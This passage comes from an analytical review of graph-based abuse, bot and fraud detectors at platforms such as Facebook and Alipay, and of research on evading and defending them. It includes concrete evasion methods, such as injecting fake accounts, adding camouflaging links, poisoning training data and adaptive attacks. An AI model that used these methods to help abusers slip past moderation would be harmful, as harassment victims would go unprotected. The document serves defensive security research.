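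One simulation had 1,000 bots in 50 communities. The average distance between two bots was 4.8 steps, compared with 4.7 between people on Facebook. In OASIS and BotSim, two earlier simulations, fewer than 2% of pairs had any path between them.

The researchers trained the detectors on TwiBot-22 and tested them on the simulated bots together with 1,000 real human accounts from TwiBot-20. A GCN classified 61.9% of accounts correctly on GraphMind, compared with 72.7% on BotSim and 80.5% on OASIS. Since half of the accounts in the GraphMind test were bots, random guessing would have achieved about 50%.

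The GCN gave the most striking result. The other four GNNs scored between 71% and 77% on GraphMind, and the GAT even scored higher there than on OASIS (77% against 71%). The results for detectors that used only profile data are best ignored because seven of the eight figures are identical to those for another simulation, EvoBot, which suggests a copying error.

None of the detectors had been trained on the simulated bots they were tested on, which partly explains their low scores. A platform that found some of these bots by other means could retrain its detector on them, but the study doesn't test how much that would help.

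Using real people for the human accounts avoids the risk that simulated humans resemble simulated bots. But taking 1,000 people out of a large network cuts their links to everyone left behind, while the bots keep all of theirs. A detector that had learned to associate isolation with bots might then misclassify the people as bots, which would lower its accuracy even if the bots were unconvincing. If the researchers had trained a detector on this mixture, it could have used the same difference to recognise which dataset an account came from, making the task too easy.

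Removing parts of GraphMind gives the best evidence that the links themselves mattered. Three GNNs for graphs with several kinds of link were 86–88% accurate when GraphMind had neither realistic follow links nor varied interactions. Their accuracy was 79–81% with realistic follow links alone and 71–74% with both. Human-like connections therefore lowered these detectors' accuracy by about 15 points.

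The bots ran on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by the standards of late 2026, and generating the network took about 18 hours on one graphics card. These computing requirements would not deter many operators. Creating 1,000 accounts and keeping them open would be much harder, but the simulation does not include this step. It also creates links only among the bots. On a real platform, a large cluster of accounts with few links to anyone else might look suspicious even if the links within it looked natural.

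### Detectors designed for these bots

Some detectors from 2026 combine more kinds of evidence to catch language-model bots. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't use a GNN, combines an account's profile and writing style, the order of its posts, retweets and replies, and scores from two tools that estimate whether a machine wrote the text. Its accuracy was 98.5% on Fox8-23, a set of language-model bots found on Twitter, and 97.5% on BotSim's dataset.

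The GNNs that Bu and colleagues tested on the BotSim data scored only 73% to 90%. But TRACE-Bot had trained on bots from the same dataset and those GNNs had not, which may explain much of the difference between their scores and TRACE-Bot's. The results also don't show whether TRACE-Bot would detect GraphMind's bots. TRACE-Bot's approach is limited against harassment, because people who write their own abuse leave no trace of machine-written text.

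Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, combined a graph classifier with separate classifiers for text, profiles and behaviour. They first adjusted each classifier's scores so that a confident text score wouldn't automatically outweigh the others. To imitate better-disguised bots, they replaced the text of selected bots with matched text from humans. The text classifier became much less accurate, while the graph classifier and the combined system stayed stable. This supports keeping links as evidence when text is easy to fake. But the experiment, like Beatty's rewording test, left the links unchanged, so it didn't test structural manipulation.

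To deal with misleading links, *RABot* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ignores those between accounts that appear to belong to different classes. It also compensates for the shortage of bots in the training data. Together, these changes raised the accuracy of four GNNs by 1 to 4.5 points on Cresci-15, TwiBot-20 and MGTAB.

That is a useful gain on ordinary data, but the test included no attacker who knew about the filter. Like RABot, CARE-GNN selects neighbours by similarity and adjusts its selection by trial and error, yet MonTi reversed 78% of CARE-GNN's correct classifications on news. An attacker who makes new accounts look similar to the target could well get past RABot's filter too.

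### A detector that withstood small changes

Some graph detectors still work when a few links change. In *Non-Intrusive Graph-Based Bot Detection for E-Commerce Using Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, Zhao, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested GraphSAGE on two weeks of traffic from an online shop. The nodes were browsing sessions and web pages, and links connected each session to the pages visited during it. About 5% of the roughly 80,000 sessions were bots, some from real attacks and some created by the researchers.

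Before manipulation, GraphSAGE had an AUC of 97, compared with 91 for a neural network that used the same session data without links. The researchers made the bots visit a few popular pages or avoid a few unusual ones. With two changed links per bot session, GraphSAGE's AUC fell only from 97.1 to 95.8. It was more robust than the network without links when one to three links were changed, but its advantage shrank as the changes increased.

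A visit to another page changes the session's own statistics, such as how many pages it covers, as well as its links, so it can also affect a model without links. In this setting, the graph made the detector harder to fool. Performance also depended on how the shop built the graph. Before the researchers removed files that almost every session loads, such as style sheets, GraphSAGE averaged an AUC of only 88, below the network without links.

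The test was fairly mild. The bots followed simple rules and had no surrogate model to show them which changes would mislead GraphSAGE. Visiting popular pages is also a weak disguise, since both bots and people do it. Random links did little damage in Yang and colleagues' experiment either, which is consistent with the view that clumsy changes to a graph often achieve little, although well-chosen ones can achieve a lot. The AUC also doesn't measure how many more bots would escape at the threshold a shop used.

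### From bots to people with a few accounts

For a harasser with three or four accounts, the most relevant tests are the single injection on Twitter and the attacks by the smallest fraud groups, which could add only one node. The Twitter study doesn't give a reliable success rate without the classifier's error rate before the attack. The fraud study suggests that one added node reverses 14% to 20% of correct classifications. This is only a rough guide, because the added nodes were articles with invented features, but it is more relevant to an individual than the success rates above 90% for groups that could add 50 nodes or more.

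Extra accounts would be easier to hide from a classifier of hateful users than from a bot detector. A bot's helper is also a bot, so the attacker has to disguise both. A harasser's spare account may post only about gardening, so the classifier has no reason to flag it. A company's separate system for detecting fake accounts might still catch it.

A harasser's main account is probably harder to hide than a bot. An account used for years may have hundreds of links, and a handful of new ones would barely change the average. Its old posts also remain as evidence. An account opened for a single campaign is more like the bots in these experiments, because it has few links and little history.

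Most harassers also lack the knowledge that the attackers in these experiments had. Those attackers could see most or all of the surrounding network, usually with some labels, and could test changes on a surrogate model. A person who simply follows some respectable accounts is more like the bots in the online shop, and might achieve as little as they did.

Hate raids and organised pile-ons involve more accounts, so the results for groups are more relevant to them. But a single program chose every link in the ROBCTRL and MonTi attacks, whereas people in a raid choose their own. Some detectors might be vulnerable even without that central control. When Choi and colleagues placed MonTi's links at random but kept its invented features, CARE-GNN still missed 80% of the fake news, compared with 89% when MonTi chose the links.

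None of these studies separately measures how often an attacker can get a harmless person flagged. Choi and colleagues designed MonTi only to hide frauds, and their error rates for the other nodes don't separate missed frauds from false flags. Yang and colleagues' accuracy figures also combine the two kinds of error. This gap matters more for detecting harassment than for detecting bots, because a harasser may want the victim flagged.

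## What is known about graph classifiers in use at platforms

The attack experiments used detectors that researchers trained on public datasets. Outsiders know little about the detectors platforms run, beyond what the companies publish.

Company researchers have described at least four systems that use connections to find abuse, three of them from Facebook. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes one that had been classifying Facebook accounts for more than two years. *TIES* (Noorshams, Verma and Hofleitner, 2020) presents a system that classifies posts and accounts by their sequences of interactions. *Friend or Faux* (Breuer, 2020) introduces SybilEdge, which finds new fake accounts from their friend requests. *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes GEM, which the Chinese payment company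 Alipay runs on newly registered accounts.

| System | What the researchers tested it on | A GNN? | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Entity Classification | Fake, compromised, spam and scam accounts | No | Live precision and an estimated effect on the platform |
| TIES | Misinformation, fake accounts, advertisers who fail to pay | No | Offline tests |
| SybilEdge | New fake accounts | No | Accuracy on Facebook's network |
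| GEM | New accounts likely to commit payment fraud | Yes | Offline tests and live precision |

None of these papers tests a detector of hate or harassment. Noorshams and colleagues use hateful posts to illustrate how TIES could work, but report no results for them.

More recent public papers on GNNs at Snapchat and LinkedIn mainly concern recommendation, such as suggesting friends or jobs. A limited search found no company publication from 2025 or 2026 that describes a deployed graph classifier for hate or harassment. A platform may well have one and not disclose it, since a published description could help people evade it.

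### How Deep Entity Classification works

Simpler rules and classifiers catch most of Facebook's abusive accounts. Deep Entity Classification (DEC) looks for the ones that get past them.

DEC's inputs are what Xu and colleagues call deep features. A direct feature describes one item, such as the age of an account or the size of a group. A deep feature summarizes the direct features of linked items, such as the average age of an account's friends. The linked items can be people, groups, posts, photos, devices or internet addresses. DEC usually goes two steps out, so a typical deep feature of account $v$ has the form

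$$\operatorname{agg}_{u \in N(v)} \Big( \operatorname{agg}_{w \in N(u)} x_w \Big)$$

where $x_w$ is a direct feature of an item two links away and "agg" is a summary, such as the mean, variance, maximum or 25th percentile. Applying many summaries to many features along many routes produces more than 20,000 numbers per account. To limit the cost, DEC uses at most 50 neighbours for each summary and draws a new random sample every time it classifies the account.

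DEC's designers fixed in advance how it summarises neighbours' features, and it learns only how to use those summaries, whereas a GNN also learns how to combine the features. Added links can still affect DEC's classifications, as they can a GNN's. Xu and colleagues were also experimenting with GNNs, which seemed to improve performance but took much more computation to train.

DEC leaves out the direct features of the account it is classifying. An early spam model relied mainly on whether someone had posted a link, and it flagged almost everyone who had. Spammers could also have evaded it easily by putting the web address inside a photo.

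Training has two stages because reviewers have to consider hundreds of signals to label an account reliably. The first stage uses about 32 million approximate "abusive" labels, which come from automated rules, user reports and known attacks, along with 260 million accounts presumed harmless. When reviewers checked samples of the approximate labels, 90% to 95% were right. A neural network learns from this data to recognise all four kinds of abusive account at once, compressing the deep features into 32 numbers. The second stage trains decision trees on those 32 numbers, using 240,000 accounts that people have labelled.

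About 94% of the approximate "abusive" labels are for fake accounts. Xu and colleagues leave out real people who break the rules from their own accounts, explaining that there are relatively few such users and that other systems handle them. This excludes the most ordinary kind of harasser, although DEC could still catch fake accounts that such a person opens.

### What Facebook measured

The main offline test used 60,000 accounts that had already passed earlier checks, half of them abusive according to reviewers.

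| Model | AUC | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| The account's own behaviour | 81 | Never reached 95% precision |
| Deep features, first stage only | 89 | 22% |
| Deep features, both stages | 90 | 50% |

The graph clearly helped, but the precision in this table probably wouldn't carry over to the live site. If Xu and colleagues calculated it directly on a sample that was half abusive, DEC wrongly flagged about 2.6% of harmless accounts at that threshold. On a network where 5% of accounts are abusive, the same threshold would give a precision of about 50%. Yet reviewers checked a sample of the accounts DEC flagged on the live site and found that precision stayed above 97% for a month, so Facebook must have used a stricter threshold there. That threshold would have caught fewer than half of these difficult accounts, but the paper doesn't give its recall.

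To estimate DEC's effect, reviewers labelled 20,000 randomly chosen users every day for a month. On average, 3.8% were abusive. Adding the accounts that only DEC had caught brought the figure to 5.2%, so Xu and colleagues estimate that DEC reduced the number of abusive accounts by 27%.

The 3.8% is a good measurement because a random sample includes accounts that every detector missed, as long as the reviewers recognise them. On any one day, sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points either way. The 5.2% is less certain because nobody observed Facebook without DEC. Some of the accounts DEC removed may have been opened only to replace others it had removed earlier, in which case the 27% is too high. It could also be too low, if DEC discouraged people from opening abusive accounts.

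Even with DEC running, 3.8% of a network with more than two billion users is over 75 million accounts.

### Why its designers think it is hard to manipulate

Xu and colleagues argue that people can easily change their own accounts but have little control over what their friends do, and almost none over friends of friends. An attacker could create a large group of fake accounts that befriend one another. If the group has no links to the rest of the network, its isolation is suspicious. If it has such links, the features of nearly every account in it will partly reflect real people. Making these links would also produce many rejected friend requests, which other systems can detect.

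Before DEC, Facebook had reported that attackers adapted to new detectors within hours, but it received no such reports after DEC launched. DEC's precision and estimated effect also stayed stable during the month of daily sampling. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that this is because deep features are hard to change, but their paper includes no experiment in which anyone tried to evade DEC.

The stable results make it unlikely that attackers were evading DEC on a very large scale, but they don't rule out evasion on a smaller scale, and a harassment campaign might need only a few dozen accounts. If 100,000 abusive accounts had started evading DEC, the share of abusive accounts on Facebook would have risen by about 0.005 percentage points, far too little to notice in the daily samples.

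The argument about control also has gaps. An account's own posts and the groups it runs count as linked items, so the owner fully controls some deep features. Outsiders can also change some summaries more easily than others. One unusual friend can change a maximum, but an attacker would need about a quarter of the sampled friends (only two, for someone with eight friends) to move the 25th percentile arbitrarily far.

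Xu and colleagues acknowledge that DEC has less information about accounts that have few connections or are rarely active, but they add that such accounts do less harm. This is reasonable for spam, which depends on reaching many people, but wrong for harassment, since an account with three friends can make one person's life miserable.

DEC also checks accounts less often as they build up a history of activity, because established accounts are less likely to be abusive. An established user who turns to harassment might therefore go longer without being checked.

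#### Poisoning and framing

Xu and colleagues also consider poisoning with accounts that look harmless. They think this would take thousands of accounts, because their labelled data covers less than 2% of Facebook's users. That figure seems to count only the 30 million or so accounts labelled abusive. The 260 million presumed harmless are roughly a tenth of all users, so an attacker with a few dozen convincing accounts could expect some of them to enter the training data. Xu and colleagues also argue, more convincingly, that a few accounts among so many examples have almost no influence on what the model learns.

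An attacker could also try to get a harmless person flagged by surrounding them with abusive accounts. DEC offers some protection because it doesn't count friend requests that the person ignores or refuses. According to Xu and colleagues, the person would have to accept many bad requests before risking misclassification, and could then ask for a human review. This is much safer than a detector that counts every unrequested follow. But DEC's linked items also include the people who comment on a group post, who don't need the author's consent. Xu and colleagues don't discuss whether hostile comments could affect the author's classification.

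### Reactions, friend requests and shared devices

TIES depends more directly on what other people do. For each post, it takes up to 512 reactions, comments and shares in order, and numbers representing each user's position in Facebook's graph. On 130,000 posts, about 10% of them misinformation, TIES alone performed worse than a model that used the text and images. Combining the two raised the area under the precision–recall curve, another summary of performance across thresholds, by almost 5 points out of 100. In detecting fake accounts, TIES added about 1 point to a model that already used more than 1,000 features.

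These gains justify using reactions, but they also give attackers a reason to fake them. The fake news experiments manipulated similar evidence. The damage might be limited here, because the final model combines just two scores, one from TIES and one from the existing model, which scores the post's text and images. Fake reactions would change only the TIES score. Noorshams and colleagues describe TIES as ready for production, but they report no results from live use and no attacks.

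SybilEdge uses the fact that some people are better than others at recognising fake accounts. According to Facebook, SybilEdge compares how often each person accepts friend requests from real and from fake accounts. Suppose someone accepts 60% of real requests and 30% of fake ones. If this person accepts a new account's request, the odds that the account is fake halve. If the person refuses, the odds are multiplied by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. SybilEdge also considers who receives the requests, because fake accounts tend to approach people who are likely to accept them.

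According to Facebook, SybilEdge is accurate after as few as 20 friend requests. Breuer reports an AUC above 90, and found that the method still worked when fake accounts chose their targets in several different ways. This is the closest result in these four papers to a test of structural manipulation. It also suggests that giving little weight to links anyone can get is a good way to resist such manipulation. If a user accepts every request, their acceptance is almost no evidence that a new account is real. But SybilEdge would miss most harassment, because people can often insult strangers without befriending them, and many harassers use accounts with plenty of real friends.

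Alipay's GEM most closely resembles the GNNs in the attack experiments, but its links are much harder to forge. These links connect accounts to the phones, SIM cards and other identifiers people use to sign up or log in. Liu and colleagues observed that attackers reuse a small number of devices and are active in short bursts. In four weekly tests, the best version of GEM had an AUC of 92 to 94, compared with 88 to 90 for a GCN.

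Alipay treats the 10,000 new accounts with the highest GEM scores each day as risky. Its security department found that more than 98% of them were malicious, and GEM covered 10% more accounts than the rules it replaced. These are company figures, and Alipay doesn't disclose what share of new accounts is malicious, so readers can't tell how many GEM misses.

GEM also adds up the evidence from neighbours that share a type of device instead of averaging it. Adding harmless neighbours therefore doesn't automatically dilute the evidence from malicious ones, unlike in the worked example, where the detector took an average. Harmless neighbours could still lower the score if the model had learned to treat them as a sign of innocence. To avoid detection, an attacker would probably have to spread accounts across more devices, which costs money.

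GEM's design wouldn't help much against a lone harasser. It ignores accounts whose devices no other account has used, so it wouldn't assess a person with one account on one phone.

### Could such a system detect other kinds of harm?

In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, Levy and Robinson (2022) considered whether a system like DEC could detect child sexual abuse on services where encryption hides the content of messages. The two, who were senior technical officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the intelligence agency GCHQ, concluded that classifiers without access to content would be of limited use for most kinds of child abuse.

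Spammers and scammers need to reach large numbers of people, which leaves a pattern in the graph. Someone who grooms children approaches only a few and spends a long time appearing to be an ordinary friend, which also makes the account look normal to a classifier. DEC can catch a spammer who is still building up connections, but by the time a groomer's behaviour visibly changes, the child may already have been harmed.

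Labeling is also a problem because, without messages to read, reviewers would depend on reports from victims, many of whom are too young, frightened or manipulated to report anything.

At 95% precision, DEC's recall was 50% among accounts that had passed earlier checks and 98% in a random sample of all Facebook accounts, including those other systems had already caught. Levy and Robinson also argue that DEC isn't accurate enough, but they treat the 50% figure as the share of all abuse on a platform that DEC would detect.

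Their point about the rarity of offenders is stronger. If one account in 10,000 belonged to an offender, a detector that caught half of the offenders and wrongly flagged 2.6% of everyone else would flag more than 500 innocent people for each offender it caught.

Some of this analysis applies to harassment. A person who torments a former partner also has a single target and may have an otherwise ordinary social life, so a system that looks for unusual patterns across thousands of connections is probably a poor choice for detecting that kind of abuse. The problem with labels is less serious, because reviewers can read public insults and many victims can report them. Hate raids are closer to spam because they involve many accounts. Levy and Robinson didn't test a classifier, so their conclusions rest on their reasoning and knowledge of how offenders behave.

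### A field test with fake profiles

In 2011, researchers at the University of British Columbia tested Facebook's defences from outside. *The Socialbot Network*, by Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, describes programs that controlled fake accounts and imitated real users. According to CIO's *Facebook easily infiltrated by data-harvesting bots, researchers find* (2011), the team ran 102 of these programs for eight weeks to befriend people and collect private information, and they evaded Facebook's detection 80% of the time.

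The same study separately reports a success rate of up to 80% in infiltrating the network, which refers to getting real people to connect with the bots, not to avoiding detection. This result is relevant to the argument for DEC, which assumes that fake accounts have trouble making real friends.

The test is useful because the researchers knew which accounts were fake and could count the ones Facebook missed. A platform can't do this for abuse it has never found. But the result is 15 years old and predates all four systems above. The test also measured Facebook's defences as a whole against bots that made friends and gathered data, so it doesn't show how well a graph classifier detects harassment or how easily someone could manipulate one.

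### Why enforcement figures do not settle the matter

Large platforms regularly publish how much content or how many accounts they act on. Noorshams and colleagues cite Facebook's figures for the first quarter of 2019, when it acted on 4 million items for hate speech and 2.6 million for bullying. Such figures don't include missed abuse. A platform that removes 800 of 1,000 abusive accounts reports the same number as one that removes 800 of 8,000. Removals may rise because the detector improved, because there was more abuse, or because the rules became stricter. The totals also combine the work of many systems, so they don't show how much a graph classifier contributed.

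Counting the abuse that remains is better in principle, but those counts also depend on policy. In January 2025, Facebook's owner, Meta, relaxed its speech rules and cut back automated enforcement. In June 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a study of nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives in the six months before and after the change. According to *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026), an article in the magazine Security Management, abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000. Violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600 (Hutchinson, *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, 2026).

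This rise isn't evidence that Meta's detectors became worse or that anyone manipulated them, because even a perfect detector leaves abuse online if the company decides not to act on what it finds. WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* reports that Meta's proactive enforcement fell by about half. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not rise in 2025. The campaign group and Meta could both be right, because the group studied only comments to politicians, while Meta's figure covers far more of the platform. If Meta measured prevalence under its new rules, its figure would also exclude comments it had stopped prohibiting.

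The campaign group's counts are also approximate, because language models labelled the comments. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that the models were about 79% accurate in manual checks. That can't be their accuracy across all 8 million comments, because the errors would then far outnumber the 78,000 comments counted as abusive. The figure presumably comes from a sample with much more abuse. It doesn't show how many of the 78,000 were really abusive.

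Part of the increase may reflect busier pages. The Jerusalem Post describes an Anti-Defamation League study of comments to Jewish members of Congress in early 2025, in which antisemitic comments rose almost fivefold but non-hateful comments also increased. Political events also matter. Christopher, in *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech*, describes another study, which found that in replies to ten candidates on X, threats and wishes of harm against them rose fivefold before the November 2026 midterm elections.

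## Tests of defences against structural manipulation

In their papers, the companies mostly argue that their systems are hard to manipulate rather than testing whether they are. Academic researchers have tested dozens of defences for GNNs, mainly on citation networks. Many of these defences looked strong until a later team attacked them with full knowledge of how they worked.

### What each kind of defence relies on

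Most defences need a signal that separates false links from genuine ones. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe several well-known examples:

- Jaccard-GCN deletes links between nodes with little in common, because early attacks tended to join unlike nodes. SVD-GCN keeps only the broad pattern of the graph and discards the fine detail, where Nettack's changes mostly appeared.
- GNNGuard compares linked nodes in every layer and reduces or removes the influence of unlike neighbours.
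- Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with a softened median.
- ProGNN learns a cleaned graph while it trains the classifier. It favours a graph with few links, a simple overall structure and similar neighbours, but penalises large departures from the original.

Adversarial training leaves the graph alone and trains the classifier on manipulated examples.

| Defence | Signal it depends on | If abusers imitate ordinary users |
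|---|---|---|
| Removing suspicious links | Genuine links join similar nodes or fit the graph's broad pattern | False links that do the same remain |
| Down-weighting unlike neighbours | Genuine neighbours have similar features | Similar-looking false neighbours keep their influence |
| Robust aggregation | Most neighbours are genuine | It fails once false neighbours are the majority |
| Learning a cleaned graph | Real graphs are sparse, simple in structure and join similar nodes | The cleaned graph may keep false links that fit |
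| Adversarial training | Future attacks resemble the training examples | It may still work if training included such imitation |

Filtering out neighbours that differ too much from an account makes escape harder but doesn't prevent it. In the example worked by hand earlier, an abusive account with a toxicity of 0.6 and four neighbours at 0.8 escaped detection by adding five neighbours at 0.05. If the detector ignores any neighbour whose toxicity differs from the account's own by more than 0.5, those five no longer count, but the account can still escape by adding seven neighbours at 0.15. If the limit is 0.3, it needs 17 neighbours at 0.3.

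A limit of 0.2 would prevent this kind of escape, but it would also discard much of the useful evidence. Even the loosest limit discards some. An account that writes in coded language might have a toxicity of 0.25 and four neighbours at 0.8. Without a filter it scores 0.525, and the detector flags it. With a limit of 0.5, the detector ignores all four neighbours and judges the account only by its harmless-looking text.

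Experiments with injected nodes follow the same pattern. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) found that similarity-based defences are strong against crude injection, but that injected nodes are more likely to evade them if their links preserve the graph's homophily. However, *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) observes that attacks that preserve homophily do less damage to undefended models. A filter may therefore limit the damage abusers do even when they can evade it.

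### Why a fixed attack overstates robustness

Researchers usually test a defence by computing an attack against an ordinary GCN and then applying the same changes to the defended model. Let $\text{acc}(f, G')$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on a graph $G'$ from $\Phi(G)$, the set of graphs the attacker could produce. The model's robustness is its accuracy in the worst case, so for any single attack $G'_0$ in that set,

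$$\text{acc}(f, G'_0) \;\ge\; \min_{G' \in \Phi(G)} \text{acc}(f, G')$$

A test against a fixed attack measures the left-hand side, which can be far above the right-hand side. The gap is likely to be especially large when designers choose their filter by studying the links that one attack adds and then test it on the same attack. *GPromptShield* (2026) gives the same explanation for why so many defences fail: each relies on a property that distinguishes false links from real ones, and an attacker who knows the property can add false links that match real ones on it.

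Researchers design an adaptive attack with knowledge of the defence. It gives a better estimate of the worst case than an attack designed without that knowledge, though both can miss the most damaging change.

Fixed attacks are relevant tests because few abusers know a platform's defence in detail. These attacks show whether a defence stops someone who is unaware of it. But abusers can also adapt, as they did to Facebook's earlier detectors.

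### The re-test of seven defences

The turning point in this research was a paper that Mujkanovic and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2022. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven to attack, usually the most cited in each category. They chose before running any experiments, so they did not select defences for being weak. The seven were the five named above, plus RGCN, which gives less weight to uncertain features, and GRAND, which trains on randomly thinned copies of the data. They left out adversarial training.

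The tests used two citation networks, Cora-ML and Citeseer, and covered both evasion and poisoning. Some attacks targeted single papers and others the whole test set. The attacker knew the model, its learned weights, the data and the defence. The researchers tuned each defence, as well as an undefended GCN, to be as robust as they could make it without lowering its clean accuracy.

All seven defences were weaker than their designers had reported. Almost half did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and the soft median kept an advantage in some settings. SVD-GCN failed worst, with its accuracy on Cora-ML falling below 24% when the attacker changed 2% of the links.

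On average, the adaptive attacks reduced measured robustness by 40%. Robustness here is a score that summarises performance over a range of attack budgets, so the figure is not a 40% fall in accuracy. For attacks on the whole test set, the score measures how much the model outperforms one that ignores links.

The paper that introduced SVD-GCN included an adaptive attack that did much less damage. A paper that reports an adaptive test may therefore overstate robustness if the test was weak. Strong attacks need not take long to develop. The first working attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour, and the one on SVD-GCN took three days.

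Attacks designed for one defence were often less effective against another. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the attack designed for a model did the most damage to it. The researchers published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences, but warned that passing it proves little. SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had not included the graphs designed to attack it.

These results may overstate the danger from ordinary abusers, even those who know the defence. The strongest attacks on GNNGuard, GRAND and the soft median relied heavily on deleting links, and an abuser can't delete links between other people. The results also differed between the two networks tested, which were small and weren't social networks. The re-test shows that the original evidence for these defences was poor, but it can't show how well they would work on a social platform.

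### What later tests found

Defences can help a lot against attackers who don't know about them. In a 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, Nettack made undefended models misclassify an average of 54% of targets under poisoning, compared with 24% for defended models. Under evasion, the averages were 49% and 32%. GNNGuard did best on high-homophily graphs, where one changed link caused it to misclassify 5% of targets under evasion and 6% under poisoning.

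GNNGuard was not among the defences that kept an advantage in the 2022 re-test. The two studies are compatible because they addressed different questions. Ngo and colleagues assumed that neither side knew the other's methods, and they excluded attacks designed to circumvent each defence. These conditions seem to matter, because the simple attack that chooses links from degrees and features was the most effective in 19 of 45 evasion tests against defended models, although it was the weakest overall against undefended models on the same graphs. The more sophisticated attacks seem to have lost much of their advantage when the model differed from the one they were designed for.

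Two recent defences have appeared without adaptive tests, despite the 2022 findings. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (Wang, 2025) removes the links that seem most sensitive to small changes. *GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides each node's features into several parts, ignores neighbours whose similarity is unusual, and leaves unclassified any nodes that fit no class. The table shows accuracy before and after the strongest attack in each comparison.

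| Defence and network | Budget, as a share of links | Undefended GCN | Defended model | Attack adapted to the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge pruning, Citeseer | 15% | 68.4% → 66.2% | 66.2% → 66.3% | No |
| GJDNet, Cora | 25% | 83.3% → 73.9% | 85.6% → 77.7% | No |
| GJDNet, Pubmed | 25% | 85.9% → 62.5% | 88.2% → 68.0% | No |
| GJDNet, Amazon products | 25% | 86.7% → 64.5% | 96.4% → 74.9% | No |

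Pruning lowered accuracy as much as the attack it was meant to stop. A platform that used it would be 2.2 points less accurate in ordinary use, but only 0.1 points more accurate under the strongest attack. Wang calls the attack "model-aware", but its false links were chosen using only the undefended model, and the same links were then added to both graphs.

GJDNet classifies better than the GCN even without an attack, which accounts for much of its lead under attack. On Amazon products, the attack lowered GJDNet's score by 21.5 points and the GCN's by 22.2. On Pubmed, an earlier defence called SimPGCN reached 77.1% under the same attack, well ahead of GJDNet. Cui and colleagues switch off GJDNet's neighbour filter for nodes with few links, to avoid unstable results. The best cut-off on Cora was seven neighbours, while the average paper there has about four links. On a platform, the accounts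 with few links, which are the easiest to manipulate, would lack this part of the defence.

GJDNet left between 46% and 78% of altered test items unclassified, depending on the dataset. A platform could send these items to human reviewers. But the figure covers only altered items, so it does not show how many ordinary accounts would also need review.

*RGDM* (2026) includes an adaptive test. The method generates extra graph structure for training, and the attacker in this test altered the final graph, after that structure was generated. RGDM still improved the robustness of the classifier it protected. The test used one budget, equal to the number of changes in a 25% attack on the original graph, and the paper says the result doesn't certify the model against arbitrary attacks.

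### Training on manipulated graphs

Adversarial training looks for parameters $\theta$ that work well even on the most damaging graph the attacker could produce:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{G' \in \Phi(G)}\ \frac{1}{|V_L|}\sum_{v \in V_L} \ell\big(f_\theta(G', v),\, y_v\big)$$

Here $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes, $y_v$ is the correct label of node $v$, and $\ell$ measures the model's error. In practice, training alternates between finding changes that increase the error and adjusting the model to reduce it. This is harder for graphs than for separate images or texts, because changing one node can affect many others.

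The changes used in training have to resemble those an abuser would make. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, show that altering links, features or learned weights can each be treated as altering the model's internal representations, which are easier to work with. But the only link changes they consider are dropped links. An abuser would mostly add links, so training on dropped links alone might be poor preparation.

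Early results for adversarial training were disappointing. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, attributed this partly to flaws in how earlier studies had set up the learning task. After correcting these flaws and using a more flexible model, they found that adversarial training was among the best defences against changed links.

The adaptive test most relevant to social platforms is in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024). In a graph transformer, a node can draw on every other node in the graph, not just its neighbours. The researchers attacked five graph transformers on the Politifact and Gossipcop news data by adding real users from other stories to a story's sharing tree. Changing 2% of the links could halve a model's accuracy. An ordinary GCN, which is an older design, was considerably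 more robust than some of the transformers.

Training the transformers on these adaptive attacks made them substantially more robust. This is stronger evidence than the retraining of news detectors described earlier, because the attacks were tailored to each model's design. But the attacker had full knowledge of the model and data, and the main tests covered only 50 stories per dataset.

### A test on computer networks

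Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2026) tested adversarial training in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*. The nodes were endpoints on a computer network, and the links were traffic flows between them. A version of GraphSAGE classified each flow as harmless or malicious, with a separate model for each of 13 threats. The attacker controlled only some of the machines and couldn't see the detector's training data or classifications.

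Adding new nodes was the least effective attack, affecting the undefended models only when the attacker added more than 100. The new nodes generated harmless traffic and weren't chosen to influence a particular classification, so an abuser might not need that many accounts to fool a social platform.

Adding harmless-looking traffic from machines the attacker already controlled reduced detection the most, even though the attacker contacted other machines at random and added at most 20 flows. Adding malicious traffic often lowered detection at first and then raised it again, because large amounts formed a recognisable pattern. Something similar might happen on a social platform if an abuser's accounts all behaved abusively.

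To harden the models, the researchers moved harmless flows in the training data to nodes with few links. The largest gain was for Menti, a network of infected computers. When the attacker added harmless traffic, the undefended model detected an average of 2.7% of Menti's malicious flows, while the hardened model detected 92.6%.

The training examples closely resembled this attack, since both added harmless flows in unusual places. Nobody designed an attack against the hardened models. Galli and colleagues warn that adversarial training generally works only against predictable attacks similar to the training examples, and can create a false sense of robustness. The result shows that a platform can usefully prepare for a manipulation it expects, even if this doesn't stop an attacker who changes tactics.

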